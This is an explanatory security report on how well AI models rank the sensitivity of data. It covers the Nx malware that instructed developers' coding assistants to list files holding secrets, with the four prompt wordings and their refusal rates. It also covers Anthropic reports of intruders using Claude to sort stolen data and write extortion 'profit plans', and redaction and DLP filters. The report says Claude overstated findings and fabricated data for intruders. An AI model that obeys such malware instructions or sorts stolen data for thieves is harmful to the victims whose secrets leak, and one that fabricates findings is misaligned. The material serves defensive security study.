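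It matters little to an attacker if a classifier confuses a 4 with a 5, because both texts are likely to be worth stealing. A one-point error can harm a defender who masks everything rated 4 or above, because any 4 that the classifier rates as a 3 will go out unmasked.

Ettin-150M reached an alpha of 0.737 against the average human rating of the original 250 texts, slightly above its teacher's 0.716. With only 250 texts, this difference is too small to show that the smaller model is a better judge. Loiseau and colleagues suggest that training on so many ratings may have smoothed out random variation in the teacher's answers. A classifier with 17 million parameters reached 0.708. Mistral 7B, a general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters, reached only 0.563 when asked directly, so specialised training more than compensated for the classifiers' smaller size.

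Some of this agreement may come from models recognising the type of text. People's average ratings ranged from 1.4 for Trustpilot reviews to 3.3 for Reddit confessions, so a classifier that could only distinguish reviews from confessions would do fairly well. Ettin-150M had trained on thousands of texts from each collection. Judging which of two emails in one mailbox is more sensitive is probably harder, and neither study reports alphas within a single collection.

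### What the judgment costs

Ettin-150M takes up about 600 megabytes at four bytes per parameter, so it fits easily on an ordinary laptop. Loiseau and colleagues have published the models, code and data, and they also used their classifier to measure how well masking protects court documents. A hospital could use such a classifier to find sensitive records without sending them anywhere. A thief could also use one to sort stolen personal messages by sensitivity, and no AI company could notice or refuse.

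Large models are also cheap to use. Meisenbacher and colleagues paid £2,031 for 13,540 human ratings and estimate that 16,250 model ratings cost less than $20. Dubniczky and colleagues used Qwen-2.5 72B, an open model, to search the comments in the source files of 100,000 papers. The search took just over five hours, cost about $50 and flagged 9,926 papers. Its findings included 47 passwords or similar credentials, which the researchers confirmed by hand without trying to use them.

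A local classifier would not have helped EchoLeak's attacker much, because the attacker had to choose the data before it left Copilot and could use only the model already there. A local classifier is useful to an attacker who has already stolen all the data or can run software on the victim's machine.

### Government records, business documents and other languages

Ratings of blog posts and confessions are little evidence of whether models and people agree about trade secrets. One Enron email in the sample asked a colleague to move trades with a list of companies into a "bankruptcy" book and ended with several people's phone numbers. The models rated it 4.2 on average and people rated it 3.8, but these ratings don't show whether the business information or the phone numbers mattered more.

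Legal confidentiality can differ sharply from what an ordinary reader would expect, so a model that judges sentences by how embarrassing they are can misclassify them. In *To Redact, or not to Redact?*, Larooij and Graus (2026) tested models on 4,502 sentences from Clinton White House documents. US freedom-of-information law lets agencies withhold opinions and recommendations that officials give before a decision. A bland suggestion to announce an expansion of the AmeriCorps volunteer programme was therefore protected, while a statement that up to 20,000 prisoners might be receiving benefits improperly was not.

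Gemini 2.5 Flash, given a one-line question and no examples, found 80.8% of the protected sentences, but only 55.4% of the sentences it flagged were protected. Qwen3.5 9B, which can run on a single consumer graphics card, found 45.8% with the same question and 80% after the researchers added an explanation of the rule, steps for reasoning and five difficult examples. Only 54.2% of the sentences it flagged with the longer prompt were protected. So a small model can learn a legal category reasonably well, but an agency that relied on either model would withhold a lot of text that it should release. The annotators judged each sentence without the rest of the document, which a real reviewer would use.

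*Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (Dobrovolskyi, 2026) tested four commercial models and Dobrovolskyi's own system on business and security documents. GPT-5 correctly classified all 100 confidential documents, compared with 99 for Claude Sonnet 4, 85 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 61 for Claude Opus 4. All four recognised at least 99% of the documents containing credentials. GPT-5 also produced its own label for material non-public information, such as an unannounced acquisition.

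The same models also flagged many harmless documents as sensitive, from 22.4% for Claude Opus 4 to 63.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The benchmark deliberately included safe documents that looked dangerous, which explains some of these errors. The documents were also synthetic, and the confidential category included papers marked "top secret", which are easy to recognise. The results are good evidence that models can spot obvious secrets, but weaker evidence that they can recognise a valuable recipe or a negotiating position in an ordinary memo.

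Models agree with humans more closely when the question is narrower. In *MuPPET* (2026), a model judged whether replies in group conversations had leaked private information, and its verdicts matched a human evaluator's on at least 94% of the samples from each of three models. Deciding whether a reply leaks information is plausibly easier than deciding how sensitive that information is, though the human check covered only 103 samples.

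Both rating studies used only English texts. The closest evidence on other languages comes from safety tests of models' replies. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports differences of more than 5% between model and human labels in six of ten languages. In English, the largest differences were in the privacy category. These tests did not use a sensitivity scale, so they can't show whether a model would rate a Farsi medical record as accurately as an English one.

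### From ratings to rankings

An untargeted request asks a model to compare items in a single context, whereas both rating studies showed models whole texts one at a time. Meisenbacher and colleagues published ten example texts, one from each collection, which still allow a rough comparison of order. The five texts that the models rated highest on average were also the five that people rated highest, in the same order except for a tie at the top of the human ratings. The order of the other five differed. But ten examples from such different sources are an easy test, and averaging 13 models hides individual models' mistakes.

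The models in that study are also old by late-2026 standards, and no one appears to have fully repeated it with current ones. Newer models may well do better, particularly at following the details of a long context.

A five-level scale is also too coarse for choosing a single item. If 6% of the messages in a mailbox of 1,000 got a 5, 60 messages would share the top rating. That percentage is roughly the share in Loiseau and colleagues' labelled texts. EchoLeak's attacker had room for perhaps one message. Asking a model to compare the 60 directly might identify the most sensitive one, but neither study tested how well models do that.

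## The Nx malware: coding assistants sent to find sensitive files

In August 2025, malware in a popular programming tool exposed the secrets of more than 1,700 developers. It stole some of those secrets with fixed code and also told any AI coding assistant on the machine to list files likely to hold more. The fixed code was far more effective than the assistants.

### How the theft worked

Programmers use Nx to build software in JavaScript and TypeScript, and install it about six million times a week from npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages. In *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's own account, Strumpflohner reports that an attacker exploited a flaw in the project's automated checks on the code-hosting site GitHub and stole the token needed to publish new versions. The attacker released the first malicious version late on 26 August, and npm removed the affected versions of the main package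 a little over four hours later.

Installing one of these versions ran a script on the developer's computer, unless it was a Windows machine. Some victims had not installed Nx themselves. An extension for their code editor fetched the latest version to check its number, which was enough to run the script (Kurmi, 2025, *s1ngularity*).

The fixed code collected three things that the attacker knew in advance where to find: the victim's GitHub token, the npm settings file and the environment variables. The npm settings file often contains another token. Environment variables are settings that programs read when they start, and they often include passwords and keys.

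The script also looked for three command-line assistants that can search a computer's files: Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Amazon Q. It started any it found, with settings meant to stop them from asking the user's permission, and told them to write a list of file locations. The code published in Snyk's *Weaponizing AI Coding Agents for Malware* (2025) shows that the assistants did nothing else. Ordinary code then opened every listed file and uploaded the contents, along with the stolen tokens, to a new public page in the victim's GitHub account, where anyone could copy them.

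This exfiltration channel could carry much more data than the web address used in EchoLeak, so the attacker did not need a model to pick out the single best item.

### Four wordings in two hours

The attacker kept rewriting the instructions as new versions went out. McCarty (2025), in *Analysing the AI used in the Nx Attack*, examined 11 of the 19 malicious versions for the security firm Safety and found four wordings:

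- The wallet wording named folders to search and patterns to match in file names, mostly for cryptocurrency wallets and private keys.
- The penetration-test wording claimed that the owner had authorised the search as a security test, and asked for text files that might be of interest.
- The plain wording described an ordinary search for configuration files.
- The narrowed wording left out source code and pointed to files containing settings.

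The last three also told the assistant not to open files, or to open them only to check that they were plain text. An assistant that obeyed could judge a file only by its name and location.

### What each method brought in

The fullest comparison is in Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath*. Wiz, a cloud security company, gathered the leaked data from more than a thousand cases.

| | Whole attack | Assistants' route |
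|---|---|---|
| Users affected | over 1,700 | 225 in Wiz's sample |
| Files uploaded from the assistants' lists | | over 20,000 |
| Distinct working secrets | over 2,000 | under 100 |

The assistants therefore contributed less than 5% of the working secrets, fewer than one per 200 files. Most were keys for AI services and cloud platforms. Although the wallet wording was aimed at cryptocurrency, Wiz found no sign that the attacker had obtained any.

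Two days later, attackers used GitHub tokens that the malware's fixed code had stolen to make victims' private code public. Wiz counted over 6,700 exposed repositories, while GitGuardian (2025), a company that scans GitHub for leaked credentials, counted 10,767. GitGuardian found another 82,901 secrets in those repositories, of which 11,168 still worked.

The comparison is biased towards the fixed code, because the malware needed a GitHub token to upload anything. Every victim whom researchers could count had therefore lost at least one secret to the fixed code, and machines where it found no token left no public trace. But GitGuardian found 2,349 distinct secrets on 1,079 of the upload pages. Even after subtracting one GitHub token per page, about 1,270 remain, far more than the assistants found, though only about half of all the secrets were still valid.

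### Where the assistants' route broke down

Wiz reports that the AI part of the malware sent data successfully in under a quarter of cases, but doesn't say which cases it counted. It saw uploaded files in 250 cases, roughly a quarter of its whole sample, so the count probably includes victims who had no coding assistant.

About half of the victims had none of the coding assistants the malware tried to use. Claude was the most common among the rest, while about 15% of all victims had Gemini and 5% had Amazon Q. Some assistants didn't work when the malware called them, because the account had run out of credit, the login had failed, or Claude still required the user to approve the setting that skips permission requests.

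Claude refused almost a quarter of the time. Amazon Q, which runs on Claude models, behaved similarly. Gemini refused less often, but almost a quarter of its attempts failed because by default it could reach only the folder it was working in.

Many of the searches that did run covered only Nx's own folder and returned the same 14 or 15 harmless files.

Out of 1,000 victims, about 500 had no assistant. If the other victims' assistants all refused as often as Claude did, refusals would have protected about 125 people. Having no assistant would then have protected about four times as many people as refusals, but fewer people will have that protection as more developers install assistants.

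GitGuardian found an even lower success rate. Only 33% of the compromised machines in its count had an assistant. The malware tried to use one on 366 machines, and the requested list appeared on 95 of them (26%), or 9% of all 1,079 cases. These numbers are hard to reconcile with the 250 uploads that Wiz saw. GitGuardian published its count within two days of the attack, which may explain part of the gap.

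### Which wording the assistants refused

McCarty ran all four wordings repeatedly on one isolated Mac and reported how often each produced a list of files:

| Wording | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Wallet | 100% | 0% |
| Penetration test | 50% | 100% |
| Plain | 0% | 20% |
| Narrowed | 50% | 50% |

A success means only that the assistant listed matching files. Claude's list for the penetration-test wording had 181,071 entries, including manuals and licences. McCarty did not count how many of the files contained a secret. The tests were also small. Claude's 20% is two runs out of ten, and Gemini's 50% for the narrowed wording seems to be based on two out of five.

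Claude scored zero on the wallet wording because it refused every time, saying that such a search could be used to harm people. No other result in the table clearly comes from refusal. Most of the other failures came from limits on which folders the assistant could use, or from searches that found nothing.

Wiz blames a different wording, saying that refusals followed the introduction of the phrase "penetration testing", but Claude always complied with that version in McCarty's tests. In *NX Breach*, an analysis for the security firm Deepwatch, Nichols found cases among five victims' uploads where Amazon Q refused both the wallet and the penetration-test wordings. Gemini also refused the wallet wording, which it had always accepted in McCarty's tests.

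These findings can all be true. Wiz gives no refusal rate for each wording, and its claim may rest on replies that mention penetration testing, as one of Amazon Q's did when it said it could not verify the authorisation. Such replies show that the phrase led some assistants to question the request, but not that they would have refused the wallet wording less often. Wiz may also have mixed up two wordings, since it lists version 21.7.0 under the penetration-test wording, while McCarty found the plain wording in that version. Both firms sell security products and were analysing their own samples. Neither published counts of refusals by wording across real victims, which would be needed to settle the question.

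The assistants sometimes refused, which hindered the attacker. Whether they refused seems to have depended on how suspicious the request sounded, much as the banking assistants described earlier mostly withheld a password when an injection asked for nothing else. An attacker can avoid refusals by not mentioning wallets or keys, but then the assistant has less idea what to look for. On McCarty's Mac, Claude's successful runs with the plain and narrowed wordings listed 587 and 89 files, chosen mainly because they were text or configuration files.

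A model's refusal also did not stop the malware's fixed code. Nichols notes that the victim whose Gemini refused to search for secrets still had the key to that Gemini account stolen, because it was stored in an environment variable.

### A test of file search

The poor yield is weak evidence about whether models can recognise sensitive information, because the attacker hardly asked them to. When given the version of the prompt about wallets, Gemini turned the listed patterns into an ordinary file-search command and ran it. The attacker could have put that command in the malware itself, where it would have worked on machines without an assistant and no model could have refused it. Wiz suggests that using AI made the attack more flexible and gave it a chance of evading detection, but also made it less consistent.

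Later versions of the prompt left slightly more for the assistant to decide, but they still consisted mostly of file types. None included an instruction to rank the files or to read the documents and decide which mattered.

Nichols describes a request that would have tested a model's judgment. A thief inside a research company who doesn't know the code names of its unannounced products could tell an assistant to find technical details of anything not yet released. The thief might also avoid taking gigabytes of irrelevant files, which could set off a data loss prevention (DLP) alert.

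### Leaving more of the choice to a model

The best measurements of a model choosing files for an attacker come from a laboratory study, *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025). Its prototype gave a model the names of all the files in a user's folders and asked which were likely to be sensitive. According to NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection*, the security firm ESET at first mistook the prototype for an active threat. The study tested two of OpenAI's open models, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, on 30 sets of 200 to 500 files, each containing ten sensitive files.

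| Machine | Sensitive files found, 20B model | Sensitive files found, 120B model |
|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | 78% | 83% |
| Company server | 72% | 78% |
| Industrial controller | 38% | 48% |
| All | 63% | 69% |

Ten files picked at random would include, on average, at most half a sensitive file, so the models did much better than chance. But many of the planted files, such as a list of family social security numbers and an export of passwords, had names that revealed their contents, so a keyword search would have found them too. Adding harmless files to its list also wouldn't lower a model's score, which counts only the sensitive files found.

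The models did worst on the industrial controller. Its sensitive files included settings that the machine needed to run safely but that were not obviously private. Raz and colleagues suggest that models may have to read these to recognise that they are sensitive.

The larger model chose files better but often refused to extract their contents, which was the next step. Largely because of these refusals, it succeeded in only 10% to 40% of runs, depending on the machine. The smaller model succeeded in 90% to 100%.

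The broadest request to a victim's own assistant in a real attack came in early 2026, in a tampered editor extension for Trivy, a tool that checks software for security flaws. NVD's *CVE-2026-28353 Detail*, the official US record, confirms that the malicious code was designed to use a local AI coding agent to collect and send out sensitive information. The instructions to the agent were 2,000 words long and covered credentials, financial data and communications, according to VPN Central's *Aqua Trivy Extension Hit by AI-Powered Supply Chain Attack*. Deciding which messages or financial records are worth taking requires more judgment than matching file names.

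*AI Agent Backdoors Trivy Security Scanner, Weaponizes a VS Code Extension* reports that this version told assistants to send their findings through every channel on the machine, including email and Slack. It isn't clear that the attacker could have read all of those channels. The next version had the assistant list only installed tools and active logins, then upload a report to the victim's GitHub account, much as the Nx malware had done. None of these accounts says what either version stole, so there is no evidence that leaving more to the model worked better than it had in the Nx attack.

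Other attackers have given models less to decide. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes Russian state malware, used against Ukraine, that had a model write a command to copy every office document in three of the user's folders. Endor Labs found malicious npm packages that tricked coding assistants into reading specific kinds of secrets, such as cloud credentials and server login keys. Daily Security Review's *Nx Console VS Code Extension Poisoned to Steal 1Password, AWS Keys* reports that when attackers tampered with Nx's own editor extension in May 2026, the malware again went after a set list, which included a password manager's contents, cloud keys and Claude Code's configuration files.

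Some malware also steals the keys and access tokens of coding assistants themselves, as Coker (2026) reports in *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials*. *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (Coker, 2026) summarises a Google report on a criminal group that sells stolen logins for AI tools. The Google report also describes criminals who stole credentials en masse within six hours of breaking into an organisation's cloud systems. They directed their own AI agents, so they didn't depend on what the victim had installed.

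## Intruders who used Claude to sort stolen data

The Nx malware had to use whatever assistant it found on a victim's machine. Other intruders bring their own model, and several have used Anthropic's Claude to go through data they had stolen. They had too little time to read it themselves. EchoLeak's attacker faced a different limit, the amount of data that fits in a web address.

Suppose a thief has copied 100,000 documents, of which 200 are valuable. Reading them all at one a minute would take 1,667 hours, or about 42 working weeks. If a model flags 2,000 documents, including 138 of the valuable ones, the thief can find more than two-thirds of the valuable documents in 33 hours. Reading 2,000 documents at random would turn up about four valuable ones.

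Most of the detailed evidence that intruders use Claude to sort stolen data comes from its developer, Anthropic. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic says it can see only how people use Claude. It therefore has good evidence of what intruders asked for and what Claude answered, but much weaker evidence of what the stolen data was worth to them. Anthropic also has an interest in how these attacks are seen, because it argues that the abilities that help attackers make Claude crucial for defence.

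Outsiders can't check the figures in Anthropic's report against the original logs. A day after publishing a shorter post with the same title as the report, Anthropic corrected the attack's speed from "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, often several per second.

### Demands based on the victim's accounts

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal it calls GTG-2002, who used the programming tool Claude Code to break into organisations, copy their data and threaten to publish it. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and a defence contractor.

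The criminal gave Claude a standing file of instructions that included a cover story about authorised security testing and a scheme for prioritising targets. Anthropic says Claude still made many of the decisions, including which data to take. Claude then extracted thousands of personal records from the stolen files and analysed the victims' finances to work out how much to demand. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000, and a few were higher.

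Claude also wrote "profit plans". The example in the report lists a victim's budget, cash holdings, salaries and donor database, followed by four ways to make money from them. The criminal could threaten to disclose the organisation's salaries, sell the donor data, extort the biggest donors individually, or try several of these in turn. Each option has a space for a price or a revenue estimate.

This is the clearest example in Anthropic's reports of a model pricing stolen material. But Anthropic labels it "simulated" and replaces the figures with descriptions in brackets, so it shows what kind of document Claude produced but not whether the prices were any good. The report also says that Claude calculated "optimal ransom amounts", which would require knowing what victims would pay. An $80,000 demand that half of victims pay brings in more on average than a $500,000 demand that nobody pays.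 Gizmodo reported that it was unclear how many of the victims had paid, or how much.

Criminals did not need Claude for this kind of extortion. Raz and colleagues recount that ransomware groups such as Maze and LockBit were already stealing files and threatening to publish them. A person can also read a balance sheet and estimate what a victim can afford.

Claude probably helped mainly by saving time, since 17 organisations' accounts and personnel files are a lot for one person to read in a month. But an extortionist needs only enough damaging material to frighten the victim, and a search for words like "salary" and "passport" might have found it. Anthropic had no similar criminal working without AI for comparison, so its report can't show how many of the 17 would have escaped if the intruder hadn't used Claude.

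The same report describes a Russian-speaking criminal who used Claude to profile people from the logs of data-stealing malware. Claude sorted the websites they had visited into categories such as "GAME" and "DARK", and ranked each person's interests by number of visits. This takes little judgment, and the number of visits could be a poor guide to what is worth stealing, because someone may visit a gaming site every day and their bank's site once a month.

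### "Discoveries" that were already public

In the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, the intruders left more of the sorting to Claude. Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, GTG-1002, which targeted about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms, and they split the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate.

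Anthropic says Claude searched one technology company's databases, picked out proprietary information and categorised it by intelligence value. According to a timeline of one database theft, Claude spent two to six hours mapping the database, extracting password data, finding the most powerful accounts, downloading the results and sorting them "by sensitivity and utility". A human then spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing Claude's summary and approving what to take. Claude downloaded the results before sorting them, so the sorting seems mainly to have shortened the human's review.

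Anthropic doesn't say how Claude weighed sensitivity against utility, or how often the human disagreed with its choices. It reports that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". Some of the credentials that Claude claimed to have obtained did not work, and some of its "critical discoveries" were publicly available. The operators had to validate everything it claimed to have found. In the shorter post, Anthropic describes the same two errors as occasional, and it doesn't give a count in either version.

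The false credentials are weak evidence about judgments of sensitivity, because inventing a password is a factual error. The intruder discovers it when the login fails. Mistaking public information for a secret is an error in judging sensitivity, and it is harder to catch because someone has to find the information elsewhere or know the field well enough to recognise it.

The mistake is also easy to make, because a technical specification in a company's database looks the same whether or not the company has also put it on its website. A model could search the web before calling something secret. The group's tools included browser automation, but Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone used it for this.

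In experiments by Raz and colleagues, the larger model found 69% of the sensitive files, the same rate as the 138 documents out of 200 in the example above. Raz and colleagues suggest that finding six or seven files in ten may be enough to do harm. That seems right for an extortionist, who can frighten a victim with a few damaging documents. But if a spy wants one particular design, there is roughly a one-in-three chance that the model will miss it.

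When Claude reported public information as a discovery, it raised a false alarm, and false alarms matter a great deal to someone with little time to read. If the model in the example had flagged 20,000 documents to find the same 138, reading them would take 333 hours instead of 33. Nobody appears to have published the rates of both false alarms and missed files for a model sorting a real stolen archive.

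### Bulk theft in the 2026 cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic describes these as its most notable cases, not as typical misuse. Several were large thefts, and the report describes little ranking of the stolen data by sensitivity in any of them.

| Intruders | What they took | Sorting that Anthropic reports |
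|---|---|---|
| Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters | Over a terabyte from one technology provider, among other thefts | Grading stolen credentials for resale value |
| Russian espionage group | Hundreds of gigabytes, including whole mailboxes | AI organised the data |
| French-speaking hacktivist | An estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes | A search engine with ranking logic |
| Russian-speaking criminal who attacked hotel-booking platforms | About 26 gigabytes from one victim | None |

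The ShinyHunters affiliates usually went straight to databases to look for customer data. A customer database is valuable as a whole, so there is little point in asking a model which rows are the most confidential. The terabyte stolen from one victim included millions of payment card records and hundreds of thousands of national identity numbers, and the thieves posted it on a public website to press the victim to pay. They also took data belonging to about 200 customers of another victim, a software provider.

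Grading for resale value would be a clear case of pricing stolen goods, but Anthropic mentions it only in a list of ways the group tested what it found, and doesn't say whether a model or an ordinary script did the grading. One affiliate found many of the credentials by downloading 1.8 million Android apps and searching them with TruffleHog, a conventional program that scans for secrets left in code.

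Claude did contribute another kind of judgment. According to Anthropic, operators often didn't understand a victim's systems well enough to find the valuable information and left the details to the AI. They could name what they wanted, such as customer records, without knowing where a particular company kept them. In one case, the thieves went from first access to bulk theft within hours.

The Russian group did most of its selection when it chose its victims. It copied the entire mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components, and stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system. It then spent several days working out the system's design, parts and suppliers, and learned about an unannounced product. Someone asking for the most valuable secret would be looking for something like that product, but the account doesn't separate Claude's part in the analysis from the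 operators'.

The hacktivist's search engine held tens of millions of rows of stolen data and let people look up supporters of a political movement by name. Claude helped build the search engine, but the person searching supplied the name. The ranking logic may only have put the closest matches first, as in any search engine.

The criminal sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for the 26 gigabytes, from the victim or from buyers on criminal forums. Anthropic doesn't suggest that a model set this price. It found that, in general, people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and handled the money. This is a little hard to reconcile with the profit plans of 2025, though different criminals may work differently.

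Anthropic says it tried to assess "uplift", or how much more harm the attackers did with AI than they would have done without it. It looks at speed, scale and depth, but has no comparable attackers who worked without AI. It makes a strong case that AI saved labour in the intrusions. In one, agents did nearly all the work of stealing login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. The case is much weaker for sorting, because most of these thieves took whole databases and mailboxes.

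### Sensitive to the owner, valuable to the thief

Information is sensitive if disclosing it would hurt its owner, and valuable to a thief who can use it, sell it or threaten someone with it. Sensitive information is often valuable, especially in extortion, where the thief threatens to hurt the owner by disclosing it. But even an extortionist can find value in information that isn't sensitive. Many charities publish their accounts, so disclosing a stolen copy would embarrass nobody, but an extortionist could use it to decide how much to demand.

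Data's sensitivity to the victim and its usefulness to the thief differ more when the thief wants to break into other systems. SOCRadar, a security company, describes an attack on the Mexican government in which the intruder reportedly used ChatGPT to analyse data from 305 servers at the tax authority. The data included running processes, open ports, settings, passwords and the keys used to log in to servers. A list of open ports is far less sensitive to a taxpayer than a tax return, but it may be worth more to an intruder than any single return because it can help the intruder reach all of them.

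Keys to AI services are another example. They contain nothing about anyone's private life, and their owners can cancel them quickly, but Anthropic explains that a thief can sell them or use them to run attacks at the owner's expense and under the owner's name. The criminal who had attacked hotel-booking platforms later got into an AI vendor's testing system and took these keys before anything else. The ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen key for about three weeks.

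The value of a fact can also depend on who steals it. An operation that Anthropic considers aligned with the Chinese government collected messages from over 100 WhatsApp groups and used Claude to profile people in Syria whom it might recruit to report on Uyghur fighters. The operator picked out people with relatives still in Xinjiang. Someone might casually mention a sister there in a group chat, and that information would be useless to an ordinary criminal but would give powerful leverage to anyone who can involve China's security services.

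Conversely, a message about a miscarriage may be the most private thing in an engineer's mailbox but worthless to a spy who wants drone designs. If Claude ranked the mailbox by privacy, as most people understand the word, the spy would have to read past that message to reach the parts list.

"Sensitive" can even describe public material. Anthropic found a Chinese contractor, probably working for government clients, whose system used Claude to score 15 to 30 or more published articles a day for political sensitivity. A high score meant that an article might trouble the authorities.

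So the close match between models' and people's average privacy ratings is only weak evidence of how well a model would serve a particular thief. A thief can get a more useful ranking by stating a purpose, for example by asking which files would help someone reach other servers. The intruders in Mexico seem to have worked this way. Gambit Security, which uncovered the breach, told VentureBeat that Claude produced thousands of reports on which internal systems the operator should attack next and which credentials to use. The attackers also kept asking Claude where else they might find government identities, so they had already decided what was valuable and needed help only to locate it.

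## Redaction, data loss prevention and decoy secrets

Companies, like the intruders who used Claude to sort stolen files, hold far more text than anyone can read. They use redaction tools and data loss prevention (DLP) filters to scan it and flag what looks sensitive. The resulting list also helps any thief who gets it. Some companies also plant decoys, such as false passwords that trigger an alarm when someone uses them.

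### How a filter works

Privacy Filter, a free model that OpenAI (2026) released in April to find personal data and credentials, follows the usual steps:

1. Finding candidates. The software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and treats each one as a possible part of a sensitive item.
2. Scoring. The model gives each token a probability for each of 33 labels. One label means ordinary text. The others cover eight categories, including names, addresses, account numbers and secrets such as passwords, and show whether the token begins, continues, ends or makes up the whole item.
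3. Applying a threshold. The software picks the most plausible sequence of labels for the whole text. An operator can adjust it to mask more, which catches more sensitive items but also more harmless ones. Many other filters simply flag anything that scores above a cut-off.
4. Acting. A redaction tool replaces the item with a placeholder. A DLP filter may block the email, warn the sender or let the email go.
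5. Logging. The system records what it found and did, so that staff can review its mistakes.

A filter's action depends on the category it assigns to the data. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, note that filters often monitor phone numbers but block tax numbers. A filter that mistakes a tax number for a phone number may therefore fail to block it.

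Privacy Filter looks only for its eight kinds of item. It should mask the payroll password in the office assistant's context, but it would leave the acquisition plan almost unchanged. To detect the plan, a company needs a classifier trained on similar documents or a large model that can apply a written description of what to protect.

### Patterns, small classifiers and large models

The oldest filters match patterns, such as sixteen digits in a row, and often check for a nearby word like "card". They are fast and predictable, but they can flag an order number as a card number. Trained classifiers also use the surrounding words, and large models can follow instructions about what to look for.

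*OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026) compares all three. Presidio, an open-source tool from Microsoft, combines patterns with a small model that recognises names. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which combine precision and recall.

| English test texts | Presidio | Privacy Filter | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| General personal data | 43.1 | 85.5 | 54.3 |
| Customer support | 43.0 | 59.6 | 42.0 |
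| Financial | 38.8 | 55.4 | 57.6 |
| Legal | 28.5 | 45.3 | 58.7 |
| Medical | 27.3 | 46.4 | 70.2 |

Privacy Filter did best on items with a predictable format, such as email addresses and phone numbers. GPT-4o, now an old model, did better on medical and legal text, where it found personal details that fit none of the filter's categories.

Privacy Filter's results vary widely between tests. OpenAI reports 94.0% precision and 98.0% recall on a large set of synthetic personal data, and 74.7% precision and 96.5% recall on credentials in program code. On the medical texts, Uppala found 81.8% recall but only 32.4% precision, so about two-thirds of what the filter flagged was wrong.

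Much of that gap comes from a disagreement about what to count. The medical and legal benchmark labels only information about the person asking the question, so masking a relative's name counts as an error. OpenAI measured 41.4% precision on this benchmark, which rose to 96.3% after further training on a tenth of the benchmark's training examples. Uppala also required a filter to match each item's exact beginning and end, while OpenAI scored individual tokens.

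Hsu and Berlin's detector found 92.3% of social security numbers when scored against their own labels, but only 23.7% when the same output was scored against the benchmark's original labels. The original labels often marked a string as an identity number when nothing in the sentence indicated one. Two other models judged a sample of the cases where the labels disagreed, and agreed with the new labels about 70% of the time. Because recall depends so much on the labels, figures from different papers are hard to compare.

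A filter that screens all of a company's traffic also needs a very low false-alarm rate. Hsu and Berlin set each detector's thresholds so that no category raised false alarms in more than 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations. That still allows up to 100 false alarms per category, or 1,200 across the 12 categories their detector covers. At this setting, their detector found 97.6% of credit card numbers in one benchmark, compared with 68.5% and 56.8% for two larger detectors. It did much worse in some languages, finding only about 65% of card, social security and tax numbers in Hindi and Telugu.

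Small language models given written definitions can find many sensitive items that a fixed classifier misses. In *ASIRF*, Priyadarshini and Ghanem (2026) had models look up definitions of sensitive items for the relevant field before searching a text. Ministral 14B found 80.1% of the sensitive items in financial texts and 76.1% in healthcare texts, while Privacy Filter found 27.0% and 20.6%. Ministral's precision was lower, at 50.8% against 67.6% in finance. The method also worked for invented categories such as "Temporal Clearance Level", which no classifier could have learned. A company could presumably write a definition of an acquisition plan in the same way.

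Large models are much slower. At the speeds these papers report, Hsu and Berlin's detector would scan 10,000 texts in under three minutes, and Privacy Filter would take about 28 minutes. A 14-billion-parameter model in Priyadarshini and Ghanem's system took five seconds per text, or about 14 hours for 10,000 if it handled them one at a time. The texts and hardware differed, but the gap is large enough to explain why Hsu and Berlin recommend running a small detector on all traffic and a slower check on whatever it flags.

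### Why masking half the clues does little

Loiseau and colleagues used their small privacy classifier to measure how much masking reduces the sensitivity of a text. They took 555 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights in which experts had marked 1,612 direct identifiers, such as names and passport numbers, and 19,197 indirect ones, such as ages, nationalities and professions. The classifier rated different versions of each judgment from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely private).

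| What they masked | Mean score | Change | Rated harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.25 | | 25.2% |
| Direct identifiers | 2.91 | −0.34 | 30.5% |
| Indirect identifiers | 3.02 | −0.23 | 28.5% |
| Both | 1.39 | −1.86 | 84.1% |
| 30% of words at random | 3.56 | +0.31 | 17.3% |

Masking both direct and indirect identifiers lowered the score by more than three times the 0.57 expected if the two effects simply added up. Masking direct identifiers lowered it by only 0.34 when the rest of the judgment was intact, but by 1.63 when the indirect identifiers were already masked.

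Loiseau and colleagues explain that the two kinds of identifier make each other more revealing. A name identifies the person, and the other details add sensitive information about them. Masking only the name may leave a description of a 43-year-old journalist from a small town who sued over her arrest, while masking only the details still links a named woman to a court case. The rating scale probably strengthens the effect, because it defines text as "harmless" only if it contains neither kind of identifier. The classifier doesn't apply that definition strictly, though, since it rated a quarter of the unmasked judgments harmless.

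Random masking raised the score. Loiseau and colleagues suggest that it made the text less coherent while leaving identifying details in place. That explains why the score didn't fall, but the reason for the rise is less clear. The redaction marks may have led the classifier to rate the text as more sensitive, though the study did not test this. The marks alone can't be enough to raise the score, because the fully masked judgments contained about 37 masked items each and scored lowest.

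### What models infer from redacted text

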